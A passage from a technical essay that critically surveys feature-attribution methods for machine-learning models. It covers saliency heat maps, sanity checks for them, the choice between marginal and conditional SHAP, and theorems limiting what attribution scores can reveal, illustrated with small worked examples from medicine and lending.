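The first factor in the formula causes trouble, however. A pixel that has the same colour in the image as in the baseline always gets a score of zero, whatever the network does with it. In the lesion example, the black spot disappears from the map under a black baseline:

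| Baseline | Score of the spot (p = 0) | Score of the skin (q = 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

All three rows use the same model and image. The last row adds up to 0.75 because a uniformly grey image already scores 0.25. For a dermatologist, the black baseline would hide the part of the picture that shows the lesion.

The straight line is also a choice, since any path from baseline to image on which each pixel moves steadily in one direction gives scores that satisfy completeness, and different paths give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight path always treats interchangeable pixels equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original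 uniqueness claims, and prove four replacements. As with SHAP, the axioms are also open to dispute. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller value all along the path, while Shapley's rule splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

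### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, works on a late layer of the network instead of on the pixels. In a convolutional network, each layer slides a set of small filters across the image. Filter k produces a feature map Aᵏ, a grid of numbers that show how strongly the filter responds at each position. Grad-CAM first gives each filter a weight, the average gradient of the class score over the Z cells of its grid, and then adds up the weighted maps:

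αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Suppose there are two filters, with weights 0.5 and −1. In one cell of the grid, they respond with 4 and 0, so the weighted sum is 2. In another cell, they respond with 0 and 2, so the weighted sum is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The map therefore marks places where filters that favour the class are active and leaves out places that count against it.

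The last grid is often small. In ResNet-50, a common network, it has 7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel image, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the image and smooths it into soft blobs. A blob's outline comes more from this enlargement than from the network's computation, so it can't show whether a small nodule or the tissue beside it mattered. The user can pick an earlier layer with a finer grid, but its filters respond to simpler patterns and the map may look quite different.

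### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion produces a heat map without using gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered one portion of the image at a time and recorded the classifier's output. The score of a patch is the resulting drop in the class score, S(x) − S(x with the patch covered). This is the easiest heat map to interpret because it shows the effect of an actual edit to the input.

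The user chooses the patch's colour and size. In the lesion example, a black patch gives the spot a score of 0 and the skin 1, a white patch gives the spot 1 and the skin 0, and a grey patch gives each 0.5. Size matters when the image contains the same evidence twice. If a model returns the larger of two pixel values and both pixels are white, a black patch that covers only one leaves the output at 1, so both pixels score 0. A black patch that covers both lowers the output to 0.

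LIME divides an image into superpixels, which are connected areas of similar colour, and greys out several at once. The map shows each superpixel's weight in the linear surrogate, so every pixel within a superpixel gets the same weight. The user also has to choose how to divide the image and which fill colour to use. Sundararajan and colleagues note that, with all methods of this kind, the class score may drop because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data, rather than because the hidden part contained evidence for the class.

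### Randomising the network

People can label where an object is in an image but not which pixels a network relied on, so they have no correct answer to compare a heat map with. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested a weaker requirement, that a network's heat maps should change if we destroy what it has learned.

In their first test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through every layer, and compared the map at each stage with the original. The networks included Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. They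 argue that if a map for a CT scan looked the same after the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have explained the relation between scan and diagnosis.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. It produces crisp, attractive maps by setting negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through each ReLU, but these maps barely changed even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost at once.

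Adebayo and colleagues compared the surviving maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model, and found them strikingly similar. They showed that in a network with a single layer of filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. That pattern changes at edges, so a random filter also traces outlines. Integrated Gradients maps resemble the image for a different reason. For a linear model with weights w, the map is (x − x′) times w, pixel by pixel. (The paper prints half this amount, which would violate completeness.) Random weights therefore produce a noisy copy of the picture.

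A heat map can highlight the bird in a photograph even when the network hasn't learned to recognize birds. Such a map may look convincing, but it reflects what is in the photograph, so a developer can't use it to find faults in the network.

### Is the test itself sound?

The first reply, Sundararajan and Taly's *A Note about...* (2018), responded to an earlier workshop version of Adebayo and colleagues' work and defended Integrated Gradients on the handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, so with a black baseline those pixels score zero for any network, and two maps with so many shared zeros look highly correlated. The workshop version had also discarded the signs of the scores. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation levelled off at about 0.4, roughly the correlation between two maps made by multiplying the image by random numbers.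 When they kept the signs, it fell to zero. Adebayo and colleagues' later paper reported results both with and without signs. The criticism is right about the numbers, but many viewers see only the unsigned picture, and Sundararajan and Taly agreed that careless displays could lose the relevant information.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. A digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and the two maps should then be similar. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. These results are example maps judged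 by eye, but they refute the idea that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. For an ordinary photograph of one object, however, the method's map still fails to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test gives noise an excellent score, because a map of pure static changes completely every time. Gradients behave partly like static, which may be why they did well. The researchers also covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred patches and measured the drop in the network's output. By this measure guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it had ranked below them in the randomisation test.

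They gave a second reason for the reversal. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if those don't respond to a lake in the background, nothing built on top of them can, so a faithful map should still leave the lake blank. Some networks also have connections that skip layers and carry information past the random part. These effects explain why good maps may change slowly at first, but they can't fully explain guided backpropagation's failure, because Adebayo and colleagues continued until every layer was random. Binder and colleagues accept the basic principle but conclude that the test should give a yes or no rather than a ranking.

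Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the score in two ways. One version averages out the noise before comparing maps. The other randomises the whole network and uses entropy to measure how much more disordered the map becomes. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and no method came first on every network and data set. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so all ten passed when the check was treated as a yes-or-no test. Even after the repair, random static sometimes ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, which is a good reason not to choose a method by these rankings.

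Researchers still use the test in 2025 and 2026, but they claim less for it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it among the measures of faithfulness, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites its shortcomings and runs it as a complementary check. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers instead of starting from the top. Sarpong and Commey call passing the test necessary but not sufficient. That seems right, provided we check whether a failure has one of the causes that Yona, Greenfeld and Binder's group identified before we blame the method.

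The original finding has also held up on newer networks. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the test on a vision transformer, which has replaced convolutional networks in many applications. For one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers in proportion to each unit's contribution, the unsigned maps of the trained and the fully random network had a rank correlation of 0.45. The routes by which the method passed credit through these two networks differed about as much as the routes in two random networks. Much of the information was lost when the method condensed those routes into a picture.

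Choosing the map that best fits the object doesn't help either. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a classifier may rely on the background, in which case a map that fits the object neatly will be wrong. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the settings that placed the most credit inside the object's outline did worse than rival methods when the researchers altered the highest-scoring pixels and measured the effect on the output.

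### What a perfect heat map would leave out

Even if a method passed every test and marked exactly the pixels that the network used, the map would show only their location. Galinkin, drawing on work by Ghassemi and colleagues, notes that a highlighted region in a medical image doesn't show what in that region the model used. If the heart is highlighted on a chest X-ray, the network may have responded to its size, the sharpness of its border, the brightness of the tissue or a pacemaker wire. A radiologist would need to react differently to each of these, but the heat map could be the same for all of them.

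A heat map also doesn't show whether making a pixel brighter would raise or lower the model's score. Suppose a model's disease score for a pixel of brightness x is 4x(1 − x), which peaks at mid-grey (x = 0.5). Integrated Gradients gives a pixel of brightness 0.75 an attribution of +0.75, with either a black or a white baseline. The slope at that point is −2, so making the pixel slightly brighter would lower the score, even though the positive attribution might suggest that brighter tissue is stronger evidence for the disease.

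## What should SHAP put in place of the features it leaves out?

SHAP's formula uses the model's output for every set S of features, including sets that leave out most of the patient's record. But a trained model needs all its inputs. The sepsis model can't compute a probability from blood pressure alone, just as we can't work out 3x + 2y if we know only x. There are far too many sets to train a separate model for each, so SHAP keeps the one model, fills the gaps with values from other patients and averages the outputs. In the ward example, we didn't have to decide which other patients to use, because the two features were independent.

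### Two ways to fill the gaps

Suppose we keep a patient's low blood pressure and leave out everything else. We could fill the gaps from patients who also have low pressure, or from all patients. These are the conditional and the marginal expectation:

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Here x is the record we want to explain, X is the record of a random patient, and R is the set of features left out. The conditional version averages the model's output over patients who share x's kept values. The marginal version copies those values into every patient's record and then averages the output. The two versions agree if the features are independent, and otherwise they generally give different Shapley values.

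Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional expectation. This is hard to compute because few patients share the same values on several measurements, so they assumed the features were independent and approximated it with the marginal expectation. SHAP's definition and its software have differed ever since, and researchers disagree about which needs correcting.

### A feature that the model ignores

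Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a very small example. Let x₁ and x₂ be two blood pressure readings, coded 1 for low and 0 for normal. They always agree, and half the patients have low pressure. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores the second reading. For a patient with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the values are:

| Features kept | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
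| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional averaging, either reading determines the other. Whichever is added first raises the value from 1/2 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/4. With marginal averaging, pasting x₂ = 1 into other patients' records doesn't change the output, so x₁ scores 1/2 and x₂ scores 0. Marginal averaging would produce the zero-length bar shown for the second pressure reading in the sepsis chart.

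Shapley's dummy axiom, under which a player who never adds anything scores zero, applies to the game v, not to the model f. In the conditional game, x₂ adds something when it joins first, so it can score 1/4 without breaking the axiom, even though the model doesn't use it. Because SHAP's mathematical guarantees hold for both versions, we can't use them to decide which one describes the model.

### The argument from intervention

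Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation is the right definition, and that Lundberg and Lee's software was correct for the wrong reason. If we overwrite the program's entry for x₂, the other entries stay as they were. Across all patients, they keep their usual joint distribution, so

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

where Y is the model's output. The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. The conditional expectation is the output we should expect after *learning* the values in S, and learning x₂ also changes what we expect x₁ to be. The whole of x₂'s score of 1/4 comes from that change.

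Marginal averaging treats the left-out features as independent of the kept ones, but not of each other. The software takes all the left-out values from the same patient, which preserves the correlations among them.

Janzing and colleagues mean only causes of the program's output, so the equation needs no causal graph of the disease. Their argument supports reading the scores as causal effects on that output, but it has no bearing on whether blood pressure causes sepsis.

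They also ran simulations with linear models, defining the correct answer as each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Marginal scores came closer to this answer than conditional ones, but for a linear model this answer is exactly the marginal SHAP score. The simulations therefore show how far conditional scores can depart from marginal ones, but aren't independent evidence for either.

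### Records that no patient could have

Pasting values from one record into another can create records of people who could not exist. Faculty's *Getting explainability right part 2*, a company blog post, gives the example of a 17-year-old in US census data who is both married and single and holds a doctorate. In a hospital, the software might combine one patient's height and weight with another's body mass index. Such records do not appear in the training data, so training did not constrain the model's outputs for them, but SHAP still includes those outputs in its average.

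A second model, g = 2x₁ − x₂, gives the same output as f = x₁ for every real patient, because the readings x₁ and x₂ always agree. But for the patient with two low readings, g's marginal scores are 1 and −1/2, whereas f's are 1/2 and 0. The conditional scores are 1/4 and 1/4 for both models. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the general point that when features constrain one another, many formulas agree on all realistic data, and these formulas have different marginal scores but the same conditional scores.

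Whether that counts against marginal scores depends on whether one reading could change without the other. If one sensor failed and reported a normal pressure, g would return 2 instead of 1, and an engineer would want to know. If the readings always change together, the difference between f and g has no practical consequence.

Frye and colleagues also tested both versions on a task with a known answer. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features that normally agreed, apart from some noise. In 1% of the records, the first five features disagreed with the rest. A model learned to detect these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should have given those five features the five highest scores. Marginal scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at low noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional scores failed far less often. The pasting had created more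 records whose features disagreed. The model was arguably right to flag them, but they distorted the explanation of the real outlier.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to reduce its dependence on the entry for sex. The original and adjusted networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The adjusted network's marginal score for sex was zero, but the conditional scores were similar for both networks. A defender of marginal scores could reply that zero is correct, since the adjusted network no longer responds to that entry. But an auditor would be wrong to conclude from the zero that men and women now got different predictions less often.

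### The price of conditional averaging

Conditional scores depend on which columns the analyst includes, even columns that the model never uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* proves this for duplicated features, and we can check it on the ward's model, where low pressure scored 21.25 and infection scored 16.25. Suppose the records list the infection twice and the model uses only one of the columns. If we include both, the conditional scores become 22.5 for low pressure and 7.5 for each infection column. Low pressure now scores three times as high as either infection column, and the two infection scores add up to 15 instead of 16.25, although neither the model nor the patient has changed. Marginal averaging gives the unused copy a score of zero and leaves the other scores unchanged.

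The paper calls the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". It also points out that two fairness auditors can get different scores for a protected trait just because one includes a column that is a perfect stand-in for the trait and the other leaves it out.

Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* considers the obvious method of averaging the model's predictions over patients in the training data who match on the kept features. If every value in a patient's record is unique, the only match is the patient. Whichever feature is added first then gets the full difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. Averaging over all orders therefore gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. When the paper applied this method to a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten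 features, the seven unused features received non-zero scores. Adding slight noise to the data would have made all ten scores identical. Counting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be.

The paper recommends filling the gaps from a single reference record instead. Features the model doesn't use then always score zero, and the user can choose a reference suited to the purpose. For instance, if the reference for a rejected loan applicant has the same age as the applicant, age scores zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant might change. But combining values from two records can still produce an impossible record.

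More sophisticated estimates model the joint distribution of the features. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) develops confidence intervals for conditional scores averaged over a population. In simulations with 500 records and five independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. A hospital could use such intervals to measure the uncertainty in the scores, but it would still have to model how all its features vary together to explain a model that may use only some of them.

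Two of the researchers behind the argument from intervention later accepted that impossible records were a problem. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, proposed intervening on the inputs but averaging only over records that a classifier judges realistic. This protects the scores from the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, and in their experiments the scores were less sensitive to correlations than conditional scores were. The method can't remove the conflict entirely. In the example with two readings, keeping x₂ = 1 leaves x₁ = 1 as the only realistic value, so each reading again scores 1/4. To discover that the model ignores x₂, we would have to run it on a record in which the readings differ, and no patient has such a record.

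### "True to the model or true to the data"

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue that neither marginal nor conditional scores are better in general. They call marginal scores "true to the model" because they credit only features that the model uses, and conditional scores "true to the data" because correlated features share the credit.

They illustrated the difference with a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal score was zero. But when they added it to the list of features to score, it received a conditional score and the other features' scores fell.

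Two further experiments showed what each version is useful for. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. The researchers changed each applicant's highest-scoring features to average values, one after another, and the predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. That result is almost guaranteed for a linear model like theirs, because its marginal scores measure how much the output changes when a feature moves to its average. Still, it confirms that an applicant who wants to change the model's decision should use marginal scores. The experiment didn't test whether the changes would make anyone more likely to repay.

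The second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. The researchers picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as their sum plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they assigned some importance to genes that the lasso had dropped. Marginal scores did about as well when the researchers switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

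Conditional scores would credit an effect of the outcome, as low blood pressure is of sepsis, as readily as a cause. The gene experiment could not reveal this, because the researchers had built the response out of the genes, so no gene could be an effect of it. Frye and colleagues show why the scores don't separate causes from effects. If a model reproduces the true probabilities, its conditional value v(S) is P(Y = y | X_S = x_S), the chance of the outcome given the kept features. The scores then measure how well each feature predicts the outcome, which is an association.

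A larger simulation shows that default explanations can identify the true drivers of an outcome poorly. Cickovic and Serafino described it in *Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog. They generated data sets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They then fitted four kinds of model and compared the feature rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other methods with the true weights, repeating this 500 times. When the features were independent, the rankings agreed almost perfectly. When the features were correlated, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, even though the typical correlation between two features was only about 0.2.

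Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure what drives a model. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they compared the rankings with the weights that generated the data, not with what each fitted model had learned. If a model relied on a correlated neighbour instead of the true driver, a faithful explanation would rank the neighbour highly, and their comparison would count that as an error. Their advice to group related features and report one score per group is still sound. If we treat the two pressure readings as a single feature, it scores 1/2 under both kinds of averaging.

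### What the software does by default

Most users get marginal scores. According to SHAP's documentation, Kernel SHAP replaces missing features with values from a background data set that the user supplies. For tree models, SHAP's default setting, "auto", uses marginal averaging if the user supplies background data and otherwise follows the paths in the trees. Another package, shapiq, follows the paths by default. Users who want conditional scores have to choose them, for example through the "Impute" option in SHAP for linear models or the separate package shapr.

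The path-based method mixes conditional and marginal averages. Suppose a tree splits on blood pressure first and infection second. If we keep only the pressure, the method weights the infection branches by the patients who reached that split, all of whom have the same pressure category, so the average is conditional. If we keep only the infection, it weights the pressure branches by all patients, so the average is marginal. The order of the splits in the tree so affects the scores. Two analysts can get different charts for the same prediction by the same model because only one of them supplied background data.

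### Which average for which question?

An engineer who wants to know which entries the sepsis model uses should choose marginal averaging and check how many of the pasted records are realistic. Conditional averaging suits an epidemiologist who wants to know what information each feature carries about the prediction, even if the model never uses that feature. If the model is accurate, this is roughly the information the features carry about sepsis too. Gnasso also describes the two methods as answers to different questions and the choice between them as unsettled.

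Neither average measures what would happen to the patient, which is what the doctor wants to know. Low blood pressure gets a high score under both, although it is only a symptom. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that marginal scores leave out any effect one feature has through another, which is why the catheter gets a marginal score of zero. Its conditional score would probably be positive, since patients with catheters have more infections, but part of that score could arise because sicker patients are more likely to need a catheter.

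## Do the scores say how the model would respond if an input changed?

Anyone who can run a model can test whether an input caused its output by changing that entry in the record, running the model again and comparing the results. Marginal SHAP scores do not necessarily predict the result of such a test, even for a model with a single input. This is true even though the software computes the scores from similar runs, in which it pastes values from one record into another.

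Let x be a blood test result, rescaled so that patients are spread evenly between −1 and 1. If x is the only feature in the model f, completeness requires its SHAP score to equal f(x) minus the average output.

| Model | Patient's x | SHAP score | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x | 0 | 0 | Output rises |
| f = −x | −0.5 | +0.5 | Output falls |
| f = max(0, x) | −0.5 | −0.25 | None |

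All three scores correctly measure how far the patient's output is from the average, but they don't measure how the output would respond if an input changed. For a linear model, a feature's score is w(x − average), the slope times the difference between the patient's value and the feature's average. A positive score can therefore mean an above-average value of a feature that raises the output or a below-average value of one that lowers it.

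People do read the scores as showing how the model would respond if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival result. A score near zero can't establish that, though it may have been true of those criteria.

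### Opposite responses behind one score

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if an attribution method is complete and linear, there is no general way to work out from its scores how the model would respond if an input changed. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

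The proof uses two models that respond in opposite ways but have the same scores. Between x = −0.2 and x = 0.2, one model is f = x and the other is f = −x. Outside that interval, both also subtract 3.125(|x| − 0.2), which bends them downwards. Each model has an average output of −1 and returns 0 for a patient with x = 0, so that patient's score is +1 in both. A different bend could produce any other score without changing either model near x = 0. If the records contain other features that both models ignore, those features score zero.

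Now suppose a user has to decide whether raising x slightly would raise or lower the output, and can see only the scores, the record and the baseline. The two models look identical to this user, who will answer "lower" with the same probability, h, for each. Call the chance of a correct answer specificity for models that rise and sensitivity for models that fall, and take the worst case over all models of each type. Specificity is then at most 1 − h and sensitivity at most h, so

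specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The scores can't guarantee a better trade-off between specificity and sensitivity than answering without looking at them. Always answering "raise" gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, at least one record in the baseline data must lie outside the interval the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must include functions with bends like ours. ReLU neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't. If we know that a model is linear, we can recover its slope exactly by dividing the SHAP score by the patient's distance from the average, unless that distance is zero.

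The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. It is the slope at the patient's record, so it correctly predicts how the model's output would respond to a small enough change. It doesn't depend on how the model behaves far from the patient, whereas a SHAP score depends on the model's output for everybody in the baseline.

### Does the worst case describe ordinary models?

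Nobody trained those two models, and we may not learn much about trained models from a theorem about the worst model in a large class. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that the structure of real data might make the scores more informative than the theorem guarantees, but they respond to this objection with a calculation and an experiment.

The calculation uses a simple family of models, f = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a standard bell curve. The paper reports that for a patient at x = 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the models. We can check this for n = 2 with a baseline where x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6. The slope at the patient is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The score is 0.4a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 2.5. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time.

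However, the result as printed requires only that the average of xⁿ lie between 0.5 and 1, which isn't enough. A baseline of the single value 0.8 meets that condition for n = 2, yet the signs then disagree only about 2% of the time. With that baseline, the score is f(1) − f(0.8), the effect of a small edit to the record. The error rate therefore depends heavily on how far the baseline is from the patient, and a hospital that compares each patient with the average of everyone may be using a distant baseline.

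Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiment on five tabular data sets, covering subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three sets of small images. They trained ten neural networks on each and explained 20 test examples per network. To find the true responses, they moved one feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded the output. They then tried to predict from the attribution scores whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

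SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but failed in many cases. This version of LIME drew its samples close to the example, unlike LIME's default software for tabular data. No method clearly beat guessing on images, but those tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, and few people use heat maps to study single pixels.

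The result about direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers took a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. That rule would put SHAP near chance even for a linear model, since it gets the direction wrong for every feature whose value is below average. If the rule partly explains the poor results, Integrated Gradients should do worse with the average record as its baseline than with a record of minimum values, since no value can be below the minimum. It generally did. A user who allowed for how far the patient's values were above or below average might have done better in the experiment, but would still have no guarantee, because the theorem covers such users too.

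### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model to find out. To learn whether a classifier responds to a watermark on an X-ray, for example, we can vary the watermark's pixels and watch the output. If the model ignores those pixels, the output will never change, so we won't wrongly conclude that it responds to them.

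We could miss a response that occurs only at values we didn't try. We can limit this risk if we know how fast the output can change. Suppose the output moves by at most one percentage point when a feature moves by 1% of its range, and we want to detect any response of a full point within a 5% change. Five evenly spaced runs are enough, because a response that reaches one point somewhere must still be at least half a point at the nearest value we tried. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features we vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten watermark pixels would take roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

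The ward's model can receive only four different records, so four runs show how it responds to every possible change. With a larger model, someone has to choose which edits to try, and some edits produce records that no patient could have.

### Useful advice has to jump

Bilodeau's theorem leaves open whether an attribution method that isn't both complete and linear could do better. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, found a limit that applies to any method that gives each feature one number. Someone who wants a different decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, needs scores that point towards a feasible change that would improve the output enough. It also seems reasonable to ask that the scores not jump when the record changes slightly, so that similar people get similar advice. Fokkema and colleagues prove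 that for some continuous models no such method can meet both requirements.

The model f = x² shows why. Suppose a person can move x by up to 1 in either direction and needs the output to rise by at least 0.25. Anyone with x above −0.375 can succeed by increasing x, and anyone with x below 0.375 can succeed by decreasing it. A person at −1 can succeed only by decreasing x, which requires a negative score, while a person at 1 needs a positive score. A score that changes continuously with x must therefore be zero somewhere between −0.375 and 0.375, where it indicates no direction even though both would work. SmoothGrad's score for this model is 2x, so it is zero at x = 0, where a move of 1 either way would raise the output by 1.

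Their practical example is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Darkening the background would have made one rejected picture acceptable, but the maps from LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods were all flat and didn't show what to change.

Fokkema and colleagues think useful advice should take priority over smoothness. They also suggest listing every direction that would work instead of choosing one. Usefulness and smoothness don't conflict for a simple enough model, such as a linear classifier. For other models, a method that is working correctly may give two nearly identical people opposite suggestions, so a sudden change in an explanation isn't proof of a fault.

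### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, criticise SHAP on logical grounds. They look for the smallest sets of features whose values, when held fixed, guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

In their example, a college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model returns 1 for every honours student. Among other students, it returns 7 for arts students from a city, 4 for arts students from elsewhere, and 0 for those who don't study arts. For an honours student from a city who studies science, honours status alone guarantees the output of 1, so it is the only relevant feature. Yet its SHAP score is exactly zero, while her urban home scores 0.08 and her subject scores −0.5.

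These scores add up correctly to −0.42, the difference between her output of 1 and the average of 1.42. Honours status scores zero because its effects cancel out over the different orders of joining. If it joins first, it lowers the expected output from 1.42 to 1, but if it joins after the subject, it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. The scores are plainly wrong as a guide to what would happen if an entry changed, though a defender of SHAP could say that they accurately explain a difference from the average. Removing her honours status changes the output to 0, while changing her home, her subject or both leaves it at 1. If the model returned 3 and 2 for the arts students instead of 7 and 4, honours status would rank first, although the model would treat honours students exactly as before.

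Marques-Silva and Huang checked how common such conflicts are across all non-constant functions with four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. The most common conflict on their list occurred in more than 99% of the functions, and another occurred in only 1.9%. No function showed the extreme pattern of the honours example, in which the relevant feature scores zero and every other feature has a nonzero score.

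Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, keep Shapley's rule but change the game. The value v(S) is now 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees that the output stays the same, or within a chosen threshold, and 0 if it doesn't. They illustrate this with a model that returns 1 whenever its first feature is on. When that feature is off, the model returns 1.5 if the second feature is on and −0.5 if it isn't. For a record with both on, SHAP scores the features 0 and 0.25. Under the new rule, every set that contains the first feature is worth 1 and every other set is worth 0, so the scores become 1 and 0. (Their threshold of exactly 0.5 would count 1.5 as unchanged under their own definition, but any smaller threshold gives this result.)

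The new scores are zero for irrelevant features and only for those. But they are hard to compute, even for some types of model where ordinary SHAP scores are easy to get. So Létoffé and colleagues also tried a quick approximation, which runs the usual SHAP software on a test of whether the output is the same as for this record. On six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the approximation never did. The approximation has no general guarantee, though, and it changes almost nothing for a model whose output is already yes or no.

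The repair also discards information about size and direction. In the ward's model, only low pressure and infection together guarantee an estimate of 70%, so each gets a score of one half. The scores are equal even though switching off the low pressure lowers the estimate by 50 points and switching off the infection lowers it by 40.

### When explanations disagree

Attribution methods often rank the same features differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model and found that their top-ten lists shared eight features. But LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

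Such a disagreement doesn't show that either method is wrong. The ward's patient had three different pairs of scores, each correct for its own question. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements between methods of the same kind to how they fill in missing features and how they divide up interactions. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share these settings, or if one method gives different answers when rerun. By that standard, LIME's inconsistency is a problem. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than Kernel SHAP over repeated runs. Patel also sorted age into bands while keeping the same classifier. The SHAP score for age often changed a lot even when the predicted class didn't, although the ranking of the features barely changed.

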